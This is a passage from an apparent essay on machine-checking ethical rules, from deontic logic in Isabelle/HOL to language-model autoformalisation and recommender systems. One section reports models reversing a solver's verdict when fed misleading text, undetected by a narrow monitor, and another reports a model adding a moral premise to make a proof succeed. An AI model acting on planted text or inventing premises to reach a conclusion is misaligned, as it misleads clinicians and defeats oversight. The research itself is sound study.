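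Machine checking helps most in testing whether a ranking of duties is consistent, because a program can find a discrepancy without knowing anything about ethics. To help assess whether the ranking was reached fairly, a program can examine how votes were combined, but not whether a relative put pressure on a resident. To help assess whether the ranking is true, it can show a committee an unwelcome implication, but the members must then decide whether to reject the ranking or accept the implication.

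Consistency matters even if Ross is right that no true general ranking exists, because patients can object if a hospital treats them differently for no reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both sides in the debate over particularism require some relevant difference between two cases that get different verdicts. They disagree about whether the judge must be able to say what the difference is. An individual might sometimes trust a judgement without being able to explain it. But a hospital that treats one patient against her will and respects the next patient's refusal owes the first an explanation, and software can require staff to enter one. The software cannot ensure that the explanation is good, since people who want to make an exception can always find some difference between two cases.

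## What a machine check proves and what it leaves open

A hospital that wants to treat similar patients alike can have a program check its advice. But "machine-checked" can mean at least four things, and advice that passes one check may fail another. Two rules from the transfusion case are enough to show this. Rule A is to withhold a treatment that a competent patient refuses, and rule B is to give a treatment that would prevent serious harm.

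### Four kinds of check

A program can check a single derivation, such as the one in which rule A overrides rule B and the doctor withholds the transfusion, but the check establishes nothing about the next patient.

A set of statements is consistent if some possible situation makes all of them true. Suppose the programmer forgets the ranking and writes both rules without exceptions. The rules still pass a consistency check, because both are true of a hospital where no competent patient ever refuses a treatment that would prevent serious harm. The contradiction appears only when someone adds a patient who refuses such a treatment. A useful consistency check therefore has to include difficult cases as well as rules.

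Model checking tests whether a property holds in every situation that a model allows. The two rules depend on whether the patient is competent, whether the patient refuses, and whether the treatment would prevent serious harm. These three yes-or-no facts give eight situations. With rule A ranked first, a program can go through all eight and confirm that the rules never call for treating a competent patient who refuses. It would also find three situations where neither rule applies and the doctor gets no advice. The search is complete only for this model, which leaves out living wills and children, among other things.

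The running program may still differ from the model. Suppose the hospital's database leaves the competence field blank until a doctor has assessed the patient, and the program treats a blank as "competent". The model passes every check above, yet the program tells staff to withhold treatment from a delirious patient whom nobody has assessed. Someone has to verify the code that reads the records, or test it on real ones. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that proof can never completely rule out such differences, because it applies to mathematical objects and not to a physical computer running a program.

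### A deontic logic inside a proof assistant

LogiKEy is a framework for checking derivations and consistency, and for testing the logic in which people write the rules. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, expect the search for the best deontic logic to stay open, so they let developers exchange one logic for another. A project has three layers: a logic, a normative theory written in it (such as a statute or a moral theory), and an application. If the theory gives absurd results, the developers can change the logic.

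The reasoning is written in higher-order logic, which allows statements about every property of a patient as well as about every patient. Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, checks each step. Two of its tools do most of the searching. Sledgehammer passes a conjecture to several theorem provers and reports which axioms the proof used. Nitpick, a model finder, looks for a small situation that makes a set of statements true, which proves them consistent, or one that makes a conjecture false, which proves that it doesn't follow from the axioms.

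To embed a deontic logic, one defines its operators as statements about possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be. System E, a logic from the Swedish philosopher Lennart Åqvist, has a conditional obligation ○(ψ/φ), which one reads as "ψ is obligatory, given φ". It ranks worlds by a relation R, where R w y means that world w is at least as good as world y. The embedding is:

○(ψ/φ) = λx. ∀w. ((φ w ∧ ∀y. (φ y → R w y)) → ψ w)

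This means that ψ is true in all the best φ-worlds. A φ-world is a world where φ is true, and it is among the best if it is at least as good as every φ-world. The λx turns the result into something that is true or false at a world x. The whole embedding takes about 30 lines of code, and users can type obligations in the ordinary notation without looking at the code.

Benzmüller and colleagues proved by hand that the embedding is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. They caution that such a proof does not guarantee code without bugs, and also recommend benchmark tests.

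In system E, the two rules become ○(withhold/refusal) and ○(give/harm). They do not conflict, because the best worlds with a refusal may be worlds in which no serious harm threatens. But when there is both a refusal and a threat of serious harm, neither duty follows. Someone has to add ○(withhold/refusal ∧ harm), which serves the same purpose as the priority in a defeasible rule set.

If two people add opposite duties for this patient, one to give the transfusion and one to withhold it, a consistency check will not catch the conflict. Nitpick can make both duties true by ranking the worlds so that none is best. A duty holds if the doctor fulfills it in every best world, which is trivially true when there are no best worlds. Yet by the axioms of system E, the two duties together imply every other duty for this patient, including a duty to discharge the patient at once. Testers should therefore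 also check whether the rules imply a plainly absurd duty.

### A duty to kill Mary

Benzmüller and colleagues ask that question in an example based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. It has four parts:

1. Companies must process personal data lawfully.
2. If a company has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. Under a separate agreement, the company must keep the data if it has processed them lawfully.
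4. The company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

Part 2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that takes effect when someone has broken another duty. Hospitals have many of these, such as the duty to tell a patient about a mistake. In standard deontic logic, the provers derived both a duty to erase Peter's data and a duty not to erase it. They derived a contradiction from these within milliseconds, and then a duty to kill a woman called Mary, although no rule connects her with the data.

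Parts 1 to 3 are consistent in standard deontic logic, but they imply that nobody ever processes Peter's data unlawfully. The contradiction appears only when part 4 adds a violation.

In system E, all four parts can be true together. Three worlds, from best to worst, are enough to show why:

| World | Processing | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawful | Kept |
| 2 | Unlawful | Erased |
| 3 | Unlawful | Kept |

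The best world overall is lawful, the best unlawful world is one where the company erases the data, and the best lawful world is one where it keeps them. So all three duties hold, even for a company in world 3. Nitpick found a model of the rules, which establishes that they are consistent, and a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary. The theorem provers timed out while searching for a contradiction, but a time-out proves nothing by itself.

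The tools can also test the logic itself. Isabelle/HOL confirmed that if the ranking of worlds is transitive, system E gains a further principle: if ψ is obligatory given φ, and φ does not make it obligatory that ξ is false, then ψ is still obligatory given φ and ξ together. In the transfusion example, the duty to withhold the transfusion after a refusal then also applies when serious harm threatens, unless a refusal makes it obligatory that no serious harm threatens. The duty to give the transfusion extends in a similar way. A programmer who makes the ranking transitive therefore also changes which cases each duty covers.

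### Gewirth's argument

A larger project took on the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts at all must accept that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. In outline, his argument runs:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
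5. So I have a right to them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL using an extended deontic logic and obtained a complete derivation. The provers helped them find and repair some minor gaps.

The derivation does not end the dispute about Gewirth's argument. Alasdair MacIntyre, for example, objected to the move from needing something to having a right to it. In the formal version, that move relies on axioms that connect goodness, obligation and interference by others. MacIntyre could accept every step of the proof and reject one of those axioms. The proof still helps both sides, because a critic now has to say which axiom is false.

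### A fox and a parrot

*Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld, 2020) applies LogiKEy to the balancing of values in court. Bertram Lomfeld, a legal philosopher, holds that a legal rule states which values outweigh which others under certain conditions. His theory has four basic values (freedom, security, utility and equality) and eight legal principles that combine them. It uses no numerical weights.

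They tested the theory on two American cases. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), Post was hunting a fox with hounds on public land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court found for Pierson. In *Conti v. ASPCA*, a parrot called Chester escaped from an animal welfare society, and a man called Conti caught him. The court gave Chester back to the society. The provers found a proof for each winner, and also one for Post:

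| Ruling for | Main premise about values |
|---|---|
| Pierson | With wild animals, the legal stability that comes from possession outweighs the other party's will to possess |
| Post | In hunting, economic efficiency and the hunter's will together outweigh the other party's stability |
| The ASPCA | With domestic animals, the owner's reliance and responsibility together outweigh the other party's stability |

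Proving both Pierson's case and Post's does not make the theory inconsistent, because the two sides start from different premises. Post's side denies that a fox is "free-roaming" when a professional hunter and hounds are close behind it, and adds its own rule about hunting.

Sledgehammer reveals unstated premises by listing the axioms it used. For Pierson, the list includes the premises that a fox is an animal, that a free-roaming animal that is not a pet is not domestic, and that the court must find for exactly one party. Lawyers would rarely write down the last premise, but the proof fails without it. If the court could divide the value of the fox between the two men, the argument would no longer settle the case.

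Other assumptions are in the definitions, and that list does not show what is wrong with them. To keep the model simple, Benzmüller and colleagues define each principle as a set of two basic values, which gives "stability" and "efficiency" the same definition, security plus utility. They acknowledge this and found the simple version sufficient for their cases. But the argument for Post is that efficiency matters in addition to legal stability, because farmers benefit when hunters kill foxes. The formal proof would still be valid if "efficiency" were replaced with "stability" throughout.

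The definition of "recommended" creates a subtler problem. A ruling is recommended if the court makes it in every situation better than the present one, so every ruling is recommended when no better situation exists. Pierson's premises imply that for any situation better than the disputed one, there is another that is better still. A finite model cannot contain this endless series. In any finite model of the premises, then, no situation is better than the disputed one, and rulings for Post and for Pierson are both recommended there. Nitpick searches only finite models, so both rulings must be recommended in the model it returned to show that Pierson's premises are consistent.

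The proof for Pierson is still valid, and in an infinite model the premises can favour him alone. But the consistency check is less reassuring than it appears. The paper mentions the option of requiring that every situation have a better one above it. This would remove the empty recommendations, but it would also leave Nitpick with no model to find.

Benzmüller and colleagues overstate the outcomes when they describe them as successful predictions, because they had adjusted their definition of "promoting a value" many times against these same cases. A fair test would use cases that played no part in the adjustment.

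### Model checking an aircraft

LogiKEy's tools test theories. Louise Dennis, a computer scientist who also worked on the rules for Mrs A., has used model checking on programs that choose actions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes one such program, ETHAN, which is meant for exceptional circumstances. In the paper's example, ETHAN controls an unmanned aircraft. A planning program proposes plans and marks each with the principles that plan would violate, such as "do not collide with people". ETHAN ranks the plans using an order of principles that suits the context.

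Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, counts plan P1 as worse than plan P2 in any of these cases:

- P1 violates a principle and P2 violates none.
- Leaving aside the principles that both violate, the worst one P1 violates is more serious than the worst one P2 violates.
- Those worst principles are equally serious, but P1 violates more principles.

Suppose turning left would damage the aircraft and some airport equipment, turning right would damage the aircraft and might hit people, and continuing might hit a manned aircraft. Both turns would damage the aircraft, so the choice between them depends only on the risk to equipment and people. If harm to people ranks above damage to property, the aircraft turns left.

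The main property Dennis and her colleagues verified was that ETHAN picks a plan that violates a principle only if all the other available plans are worse. The model checker examines what the agent does for every combination of incoming information. They varied this information in three ways:

| What varied | What stayed fixed | What the check confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Which principles each plan violates | Nothing about what the plans involve | ETHAN picks the least unethical plan |
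| Which plans are available | The consequences of each plan | It lands on a road only if no field is available |
| Whether plans succeed | The plans and their consequences | It picks the least unethical plan |

The number of situations depends heavily on what varies. With four principles, a plan can violate any of 16 combinations of them, so three plans give up to 16³ = 4,096 situations. With eight principles and six plans, the maximum rises to 256⁶, or about 281 trillion. If the consequences are fixed and only the availability of the six plans varies, there are just 64 situations.

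The proof takes the marks on the plans as given. If the planner fails to detect that a field is full of people, ETHAN may choose to land there, and the verified property will still be true.

### Values that change with the context

A ranking of values that is right on an ordinary evening may be wrong in a fire. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, handle this by attaching a condition to each change in values. Their program, JUNO, controls a smart home and can turn on the lights, start the children's games console or evacuate the house. In each cycle, it takes in new information, identifies which contexts apply, updates the values, and uses an ethical reasoner to determine which actions are permissible.

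Dennis and colleagues tried a utilitarian reasoner, which adds up the value of the consequences, and a Kantian one, which forbids using people as a means unless they also benefit from the goal. If the children are noisy while a parent wants to watch television, the home switches on the console to quieten them under the utilitarian reasoner but not under the Kantian one. If the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, the home switches it on under both, because the children benefit from the presents. The Kantian reasoner only vetoes actions, so on a quiet evening it permits evacuating the house just as it permits turning on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore let the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions the Kantian one permits.

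They then verified one safety property for both versions:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

The proved property is that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate the house. The proof covers every sequence of contexts in the model. The property depends on the agent's belief, so it still holds if a broken smoke detector leaves the agent unaware of a real fire. It requires only an attempt, so it also holds if a jammed door prevents the evacuation. It sets no deadline for the attempt.

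Even so, simple properties like this are worth checking. In the example "the smart home that would not evacuate" from Dennis's slides, being safe has a value of 10 and leaving the house has a value of -1. The reasoner follows the principle of double effect, which allows an act to have bad side effects but forbids intending a bad effect. The listed values suggest two possible reasons the home would not evacuate. The first is that leaving the house counts as slightly bad and is the means to safety, so a reasoner that treats means as intended would forbid it. The second is that people cannot find their way out in the dark, so trying to evacuate them without turning on the lights achieves nothing. Each value looks harmless by itself. In the later version, leaving the house has a value of 0 during a fire.

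Dennis and colleagues require contexts to be consistent, meaning two contexts that can apply together must not give the same consequence different values. For a medical adviser, this requirement would rule out a "refusal" context that gives treatment a negative value alongside an "emergency" context that gives it a positive one. Someone has to settle that conflict before verification starts. Dennis and colleagues leave the handling of conflicting contexts to later work.

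### What a proof does for its premises

Defenders of machine checking have good evidence that it finds mistakes people miss. The theorem prover LEO-II found that the axioms in Kurt Gödel's formal argument for the existence of God contradicted one another, which nobody had noticed. Automated tools verified a corrected version by the logician Dana Scott. They also confirmed that Gödel's theory implies that there are no contingent truths, which would leave no room for free will. If a short argument by a logician as skilled as Gödel contained a hidden contradiction, a hospital's rule book probably does too.

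Critics reply that a check certifies the inference and not the premises, so a derivation from the opposite ranking of autonomy and beneficence would also pass. They worry that staff will take "formally verified" to mean that the advice itself has been shown to be right. Discussing software in 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis likewise argued that people trust a mathematical theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, used it and failed to break it, whereas hardly anyone reads a long proof that a program has produced.

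The researchers who build these systems share some of the critics' concerns. Dennis and colleagues write that the danger of such work is that people will mistake it for a complete solution. They ask whose ethics the encoding captures and whom the developers left out, and point out that people could use the same techniques to encode unethical behaviour.

The critics are right about what a proof establishes, but their objection applies more to careless reporting than to checking. A report that calls a program "verified" should always state the property proved and the premises assumed. For example, an ethics committee can assess the claim that "the program never recommends treatment when its records show a competent refusal, given these six rules." The fox case shows that the committee should also read the definitions and ask whether a model that the tools produce as evidence of consistency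 makes moral sense. People still have to decide by moral argument whether to accept the premises, and check whether the premises correctly translate the original norms.

### The cost

Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can determine for every statement whether it is a theorem. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre argue that this often does not matter in practice. Many useful fragments are decidable, including the basic version of system E, and Isabelle/HOL passes such problems to specialised solvers. The proof for Post took about 20 seconds. But when a problem is too hard, the user may get a time-out instead of an answer. A master's student who embedded a logic of action and time found that the model finder could not handle it, because that logic requires infinite models.

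Decision-support software has more time to reason than robots do. Dennis and Fisher note that a machine preventing an accident must reason in fractions of a second, while a system advising a committee would have minutes. Model checking can also take place before anyone uses the software. JUNO's own calculations grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of actions and consequences, but Dennis and colleagues report neither running times nor state counts for the verification.

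Skilled people are probably the scarcer resource. In the study of the fox and the parrot, a legal philosopher and two computer scientists wrote, tested and revised their work many times to model two short cases. Someone must also understand higher-order logic well enough to embed each new logic in it and prove the embedding faithful. Ready-made embeddings reduce this work, and students at several levels have completed projects with LogiKEy. A hospital would still need its clinicians to explain the rules to a logician and judge the resulting models. It would also have to repeat the checks whenever it changed a rule. If a change breaks a verified property, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a particular situation where the property fails. Staff can use it to see which kind of patient the new rule would affect.

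## Turning norms and case facts into logic with language models

A checked derivation is only as reliable as the norms and facts it uses, and someone has to translate those from ordinary language into logic. In most of the work described so far, experts did this by hand, which was slow even for the two short cases about the fox and the parrot. A hospital has hundreds of pages of policy, and new case notes every hour. A language model can translate a page in seconds, so researchers have started connecting these models to solvers and proof assistants. They call the automatic translation autoformalisation.

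### One sentence, two translations

Suppose a hospital's consent policy contains this sentence: "Staff must not treat a patient who has not consented, but in an emergency they must give life-saving treatment without waiting for consent." Let E mean that there is an emergency, C that the patient has consented, R that the patient has refused, and T that staff give a treatment that would save the patient's life. O means "ought", as before. Here are two plausible translations:

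| | Duty to treat | Duty not to treat |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 1 | E → OT | ¬C ∧ ¬E → O¬T |
| Reading 2 | E ∧ ¬R → OT | ¬C ∧ (¬E ∨ R) → O¬T |

In reading 1, an emergency removes the need for consent altogether. In reading 2, "waiting for consent" applies only when the patient has not answered yet, so staff must still respect a refusal. Under both readings, staff must treat an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows. But if a competent patient is bleeding heavily and refuses a transfusion, staff must give it under reading 1 and withhold it under reading 2.

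Both readings are consistent, and a proof assistant would accept a derivation from either. Translating the formulas back into English would not help much, because the translation of reading 1 is almost the same as the original sentence. The difference appears only when somebody asks what the policy requires for this patient.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematics. Programmers can run tests on code, but no similar test shows whether a formula means the same thing as a sentence. *FaithformBench* (2026) explains why checking the truth of the result is not enough. If a valid argument becomes false in translation, the translation is wrong. But a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every valid argument and "0 = 1" for every invalid one would always pass this test, even though its output was unrelated to what the arguments said.

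### The usual pipeline

Most systems that join a language model to a solver work roughly like this:

1. A language model reads the norms and the case and writes them as rules and facts in a formal language.
2. A program checks that the formulas are well formed and do not contradict one another.
3. A solver or theorem prover tries to derive the conclusion or refute it.
4. If the attempt fails, the program returns the failed step to the language model, which rewrites a formula or adds a premise. The program then tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
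5. A language model words the result for the user.

The consistency check and the derivation are exact. A language model produces the translation, the repairs and the final wording, and each can contain errors that the solver doesn't detect.

### Repairs that add a moral premise

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested how much the choice of logic affects such a pipeline. They wrote or adapted 103 short arguments, 47 of them in bioethics. Each has premises, a conclusion, and an explanation in English that is supposed to connect the two. GPT-4o or an early DeepSeek model translated each argument, and Isabelle/HOL tried to prove the conclusion, with up to three rounds of repair. The researchers used LogiKEy to switch between logics. GPT-4o's results were:

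| Logic | Arguments proved | Average time when successful | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 40% | 104 s | 3% |
| KD (standard deontic logic) | 78% | 59 s | 2% |
| System E | 51% | 65 s | 13% |
| Carmo and Jones's deontic logic | 75% | 50 s | 6% |

DeepSeek's results were similar, at 43 per cent for first-order logic and 77 per cent for KD. First-order logic did best on everyday reasoning but worse on ethics. It has no operator for duty, so the translation has to add even the premise that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

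These percentages measure how often the prover found a proof, not how often the translation was right. KD has the highest rate, but it breaks down when somebody violates a duty, as in the data protection example, where it led to a duty to kill Mary. A hospital that chose its logic by success rate would choose KD despite this flaw.

One of the arguments concerns a patient who is severely confused by a fever and refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. It concludes that you ought to give the treatment. According to the explanation, the refusal is not autonomous, so it no longer counts as a reason against treatment, and the benefit remains a reason for it. The prover couldn't derive "you ought to treat" from "there is a reason to treat". Using Carmo and Jones's logic, GPT-4o filled this gap by adding the premise that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous,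 and the proof then succeeded. It failed in the other three logics, where "is a reason for" was mostly represented as an unanalysed statement with no logical connection to "ought".

The new premise is a priority, like line 6 of the transfusion derivation, and a language model wrote it to complete the proof. Most doctors would accept it, but the pipeline starts with a conclusion and looks for premises that yield it. If it had started with the conclusion that you ought not to treat, a repair could have added the opposite priority, and the prover would have accepted that proof too.

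Farjami and colleagues say they make no claim about which verdicts are right and have not assessed whether people would find the added premises natural. Those limits are reasonable in a study of how explanations support verdicts, but software for clinicians would need to mark every premise that a repair added and not use it until a person approved it.

### Facts that never reach the solver

Errors in the facts are harder to notice than errors in the norms because they affect one case at a time. Suppose a nurse writes, "Refused transfusion at 9. Daughter says he has been muddled since Tuesday." If the language model records the refusal but not the confusion, the solver correctly derives that staff should withhold the transfusion, and nothing in the derivation shows that a fact is missing. GRACE's therapy assistant has the same weakness because its rule about reporting harm applies only after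 something has classified a patient's message as a sign of foreseeable harm.

The largest test of fact extraction in ethics used online disputes. On a Reddit forum, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. After 18 hours, the forum adopts the verdict of the most popular comment. Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, wanted good reasoning to count for more than popularity. They selected 600 contentious posts and had GPT-5.1 read the comments. For each comment, the model recorded 1 or 0 for four features of the poster's conduct: harm, intent, empathy and apology. It also rated the quality of the comment on five scales from 1 to 5. Two formulas turn these ratings into weights between 2 and 50:

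- for harm and intent: (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias;
- for empathy and apology: (ethical principle + fairness) × freedom from bias.

The solver Z3 then finds the set of features that minimises the total weight of the comments it contradicts. Fixed rules turn these features into a verdict. The poster is at fault if they did intentional harm and not at fault if they did no harm. When the harm was accidental, nobody is at fault if the poster showed empathy or apologised; otherwise everybody is.

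Suppose one careful comment with a weight of 45 says that the poster did harm, and two careless ones with weights of 12 each deny it. Accepting the harm contradicts comments with a total weight of 24, and denying it contradicts one with a weight of 45, so Z3 accepts it. No constraint connects one feature with another, so Z3 just takes a weighted vote on each one separately and has no inconsistency to detect. A spreadsheet would give the same results, although Munir and colleagues describe the solver as enforcing coherence. In one of their examples, an expert with a weight of 50 prevails over ten trolls with weights of 5 each, but the trolls' weights also add up to 50, so Z3 could return either answer.

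The system changed the forum's verdict on 372 of the 600 posts (62 per cent), usually from "not at fault" to "at fault". Reviewers compared 400 of GPT-5.1's records with the comments and found that 81 per cent matched. In 7 per cent, the model had attributed something to the wrong person. In a separate test, three reviewers judged 50 posts without seeing the forum's verdict or the solver's features, and agreed with the system on 86 per cent of them.

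These checks are better than most in this field, but a clinical program would have less room for error. It may have only one note to read, whereas a mistake about one comment matters little when dozens of others discuss the same quarrel. The 1-or-0 format also has no value for "not mentioned". If a comment does not mention an apology and the model enters 0, Z3 treats this as evidence that the poster did not apologise. In a hospital, the same format could turn a note that doesn't mention confusion into evidence that the patient is competent.

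The features themselves may be the wrong ones. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leave out consent and differences in power, and that Z3 cannot recover omitted context. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is a general problem. They find no general method for identifying which features of a situation matter morally, which a system has to do before applying any norm. Tests of moral reasoning therefore cover only the features their designers anticipated.

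### Contradictions that come from the translation

A poor translation can also create a conflict that is not in the text. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in the answers that three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B) gave to moral questions. They combined four scenarios with three schools of ethics and wrote three versions of a question for each combination, changing only the framing. The models gave 108 answers in total. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, and the researchers compared the three answers in each set pair by pair.

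They report contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent. That figure comes from one scenario under one school, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all the scenarios, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 per cent.

Some of these conflicts depend on how the translators interpreted the wording. In one scenario, a library manager can support small branches or expand busy ones. Llama called supporting the small branches "morally justifiable" and "morally correct" in one answer, but said in another that favouring the busy branches might be justifiable too. The translators turned "morally correct" into an obligation to support the small branches, which rules out the alternative. If "morally correct" only means "permissible", the two answers are compatible.

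Another example concerns a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. Llama said in one answer that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. The translation renders "depends on" as "if and only if". It also uses a single symbol for "the choice is right", although one question was about lying to the mother and the other about telling her the truth. Even so, the resulting formulas can all be true together, so a solver would have reported no contradiction. Nokhiz and colleagues still counted a conflict because the two conditions differ in meaning.

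The models may well have contradicted themselves, but the study does not establish how often. It does illustrate an advantage of formalisation over judging by intuition whether two paragraphs clash, because a critic can point to the exact symbol where a translation went wrong.

### Checking the steps and wording the result

Solvers are most useful for checking whether one statement follows from others. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check a language model's reasoning as the model produces it. The model must divide each step into the premises it relies on, any background assumption (such as "a father is a parent"), and a conclusion. Another model call translates these into formulas. The solver adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the conclusion follows.

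Each step then gets a score based partly on the solver's result and partly on whether the premises and assumptions are consistent, acceptable and grounded in the source text. If the score is too low, the program discards the step, reports the failure to the model, and has it continue from the last good step. This makes mistakes less likely to spread to later steps.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight benchmarks, none of them about ethics. LogicTrack did better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning in 133 of 168 comparisons. The benchmark closest to applying a hospital policy is SARA, a set of questions about American tax law. LogicTrack raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SARA from 60 to 73 per cent and reduced the share of its steps that failed the solver's check from 33 to 11 per cent.

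More verified steps did not always mean more correct answers. On LogiQA, a test of logical reading comprehension, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that failed the check fell from 46 to 16 per cent, but its accuracy fell too, from 62 to 55 per cent. A model can reason validly from a misread question and still get the wrong answer. For Gemini 2.5, the share of unverified steps rose on three of the eight benchmarks, including SARA. The solver cannot determine whether an assumption is grounded in the source text, so LogicTrack leaves that to a separate judge.

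A language model usually reports the solver's result to the user. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) tested whether models do this correctly. They gave five open models small logic problems along with answers from the Z3 solver, which a second method had confirmed. With neutral instructions, only Llama-3.1-8B reversed any results, in 4 of 240 cases.

The models did much worse when their input included text designed to mislead them. On average, they reported the opposite of the solver's result in 61 per cent of cases. A warning not to trust such text reduced this to 14 per cent. In more than half of the reversals without the warning, the model repeated the solver's result correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion from it. A monitor that checked only whether the model had quoted the solver correctly would have missed these.

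The problems were artificial and the models fairly small, but a clinical program also reads letters and messages written by other people. Huang and Deng recommend removing the language model from this last step wherever the answer follows directly from the solver's result. If the derivation ends in "do not give the transfusion", the program can print a fixed sentence to that effect. A language model could still write the explanation, but somebody would have to check it against the derivation.

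### Who does the work now

Optimists hold that language models remove the labour that confined formal methods to small examples. They can point out that GPT-4o translated 103 arguments into four logics, which would have taken a logician weeks. Farjami and colleagues add that a suitable logic reduces the tedious work of defining how reasons, duties and verdicts are connected. Better language models than the ones in these studies are also already available, and they will probably make fewer mistakes.

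Sceptics answer that the judgement has only moved into the translation, where nobody checks it. A better model would still have to choose between the two readings of the consent policy, and the policy's wording does not determine which is right. Kierans and colleagues point out that there is no shared set of correct answers for how moral norms apply to cases, so developers can't measure how often a model chooses well. They call for experts to build such a set.

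The sceptics are right about what a solver can detect:

| Error | Does a solver catch it? |
|---|---|
| Two rules demand incompatible acts | Yes, if the test cases include one where both apply |
| A conclusion does not follow from the premises | Yes |
| A fact is missing | No |
| The translation misreads a norm | Only if the misreading causes a contradiction |
| A repair adds a doubtful priority | Only if it contradicts another premise |

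People therefore have to check the rest, but they have seldom done so. Munir and colleagues reviewed facts and verdicts, and annotators helped Nokhiz and colleagues with their translations. None of the five studies had clinicians or lawyers check a translated policy.

Research on mathematics suggests ways to make such checks less laborious. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) links parts of a text to parts of its translation and labels each link as faithful or not, so a reviewer can see which phrase was mistranslated. It also tests whether an evaluator recognises when the source leaves a reading open, as an evaluator should with "without waiting for consent". *The Faithfulness Gap* proposes generating probes, which are statements whose logical relation to the original text is known in advance, and testing whether they have the same relation to the formula.

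A clinician could use probes without knowing any logic. The consent policy depends on whether there is an emergency and whether the patient has consented, refused or not answered, which makes six possible situations. The two readings disagree only when a patient refuses in an emergency. Given both translations, a solver can find that situation automatically, and the hospital then has one question for the people who wrote the policy. This works only if a person or model has proposed the second reading. If every translation contains the same mistake, the solver finds no disagreement.

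Language models save most of the labour of writing formulas, but the hospital still has to decide what its norms mean. This is manageable for policies, because staff can check a translated policy once and use it for thousands of patients until someone changes it. Case facts need checking for each patient, because every patient brings new ones and checking a sample of past records can't establish that today's are complete. Before running the solver, the program should list the facts it has extracted and those it found no information about, and ask the doctor to confirm the list. For the man who refused his transfusion at nine, the entry "competence: not recorded" would be enough to prompt someone to go back and assess him.

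## Conflicting duties in recommender systems

A program that advises on a refused transfusion compares two or three actions for one patient, and a doctor can confirm the facts first. A recommender system may have to sort ten thousand films or several hundred meals, many times a day, with nobody checking the inputs. Most of its information about users is inferred from their past ratings and purchases. A doctor can respect a patient's autonomy by following the patient's decision, but a recommender usually has only a prediction of what the user would decide.

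More people also have a stake in the result. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, reviewed the research and found six areas of concern:

- inappropriate content, such as items that offend a user's values;
- privacy, including what a system can infer about one person from other people's behaviour;
- autonomy and personal identity, when a system nudges users, narrows their options or tries to keep them hooked;
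- opacity, when users can't find out why they see an item;
- fairness between groups of users, and between users and suppliers;
- social effects, such as political polarisation and the spread of propaganda against vaccines.

They also found that most of this research considers only the person who receives the recommendation. But recommendations also affect suppliers, who want customers to see their products, the platform, which wants revenue, and the public, which lives with the social effects. Some also concern a third party, such as a friend whose birthday is coming up.

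These interests can conflict even in an ordinary shop. Some online shops promote unpopular items to reduce unsold stock, which helps the business but makes recommendations less accurate for the user. Milano and colleagues think this can be legitimate, but they object to treating the supplier's interest as a "bias" added to the system, because that makes it harder to ask how much the interest should count.

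Fairness to suppliers raises a problem that the clinical examples did not. Suppose two cafés suit nearly everyone equally well, but one has a predicted rating of 4.41 and the other 4.40. A system that sorts by rating puts the first café on top for every user. Each recommendation is defensible, yet the second café may get no customers. A rule applied to one café and one user at a time can't detect this unfairness, because it only appears across thousands of lists.

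### Arguments for and against a song

Several recommenders use García and Simari's Defeasible Logic Programming, which compares whole arguments and can leave a question undecided. Chesñevar, Maguitman and González set out the general approach in 2009. Briguez, Budán and colleagues, in *Towards an Argument-based Music Recommender System*, applied it to music three years later. They wanted rules to refine the suggestions of a statistical method, which works well but can't easily give users its reasons. Such a system works like this:

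1. A statistical method proposes candidates, such as songs that similar users liked.
2. For each candidate, the program builds arguments from rules that conclude "recommend" or "do not recommend", and fetches the facts they need from a database.
3. The program puts an argument for recommending the song at the root of a tree. Below it go the arguments that defeat it, below those the arguments that defeat them, and so on.
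4. It marks the tree from the bottom up. An argument is undefeated if every argument directly below it is defeated, or if there are none.
5. If the root is undefeated, the program recommends the song.

An attacking argument defeats its target if a stated priority favours the attacker. If no priority decides between them, the more specific argument prevails. If neither is more specific, each defeats the other.

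In their example, the program considers whether to recommend Shakira's "Rabiosa" to a user called Lidia:

| Place in the tree | Argument | Mark |
|---|---|---|
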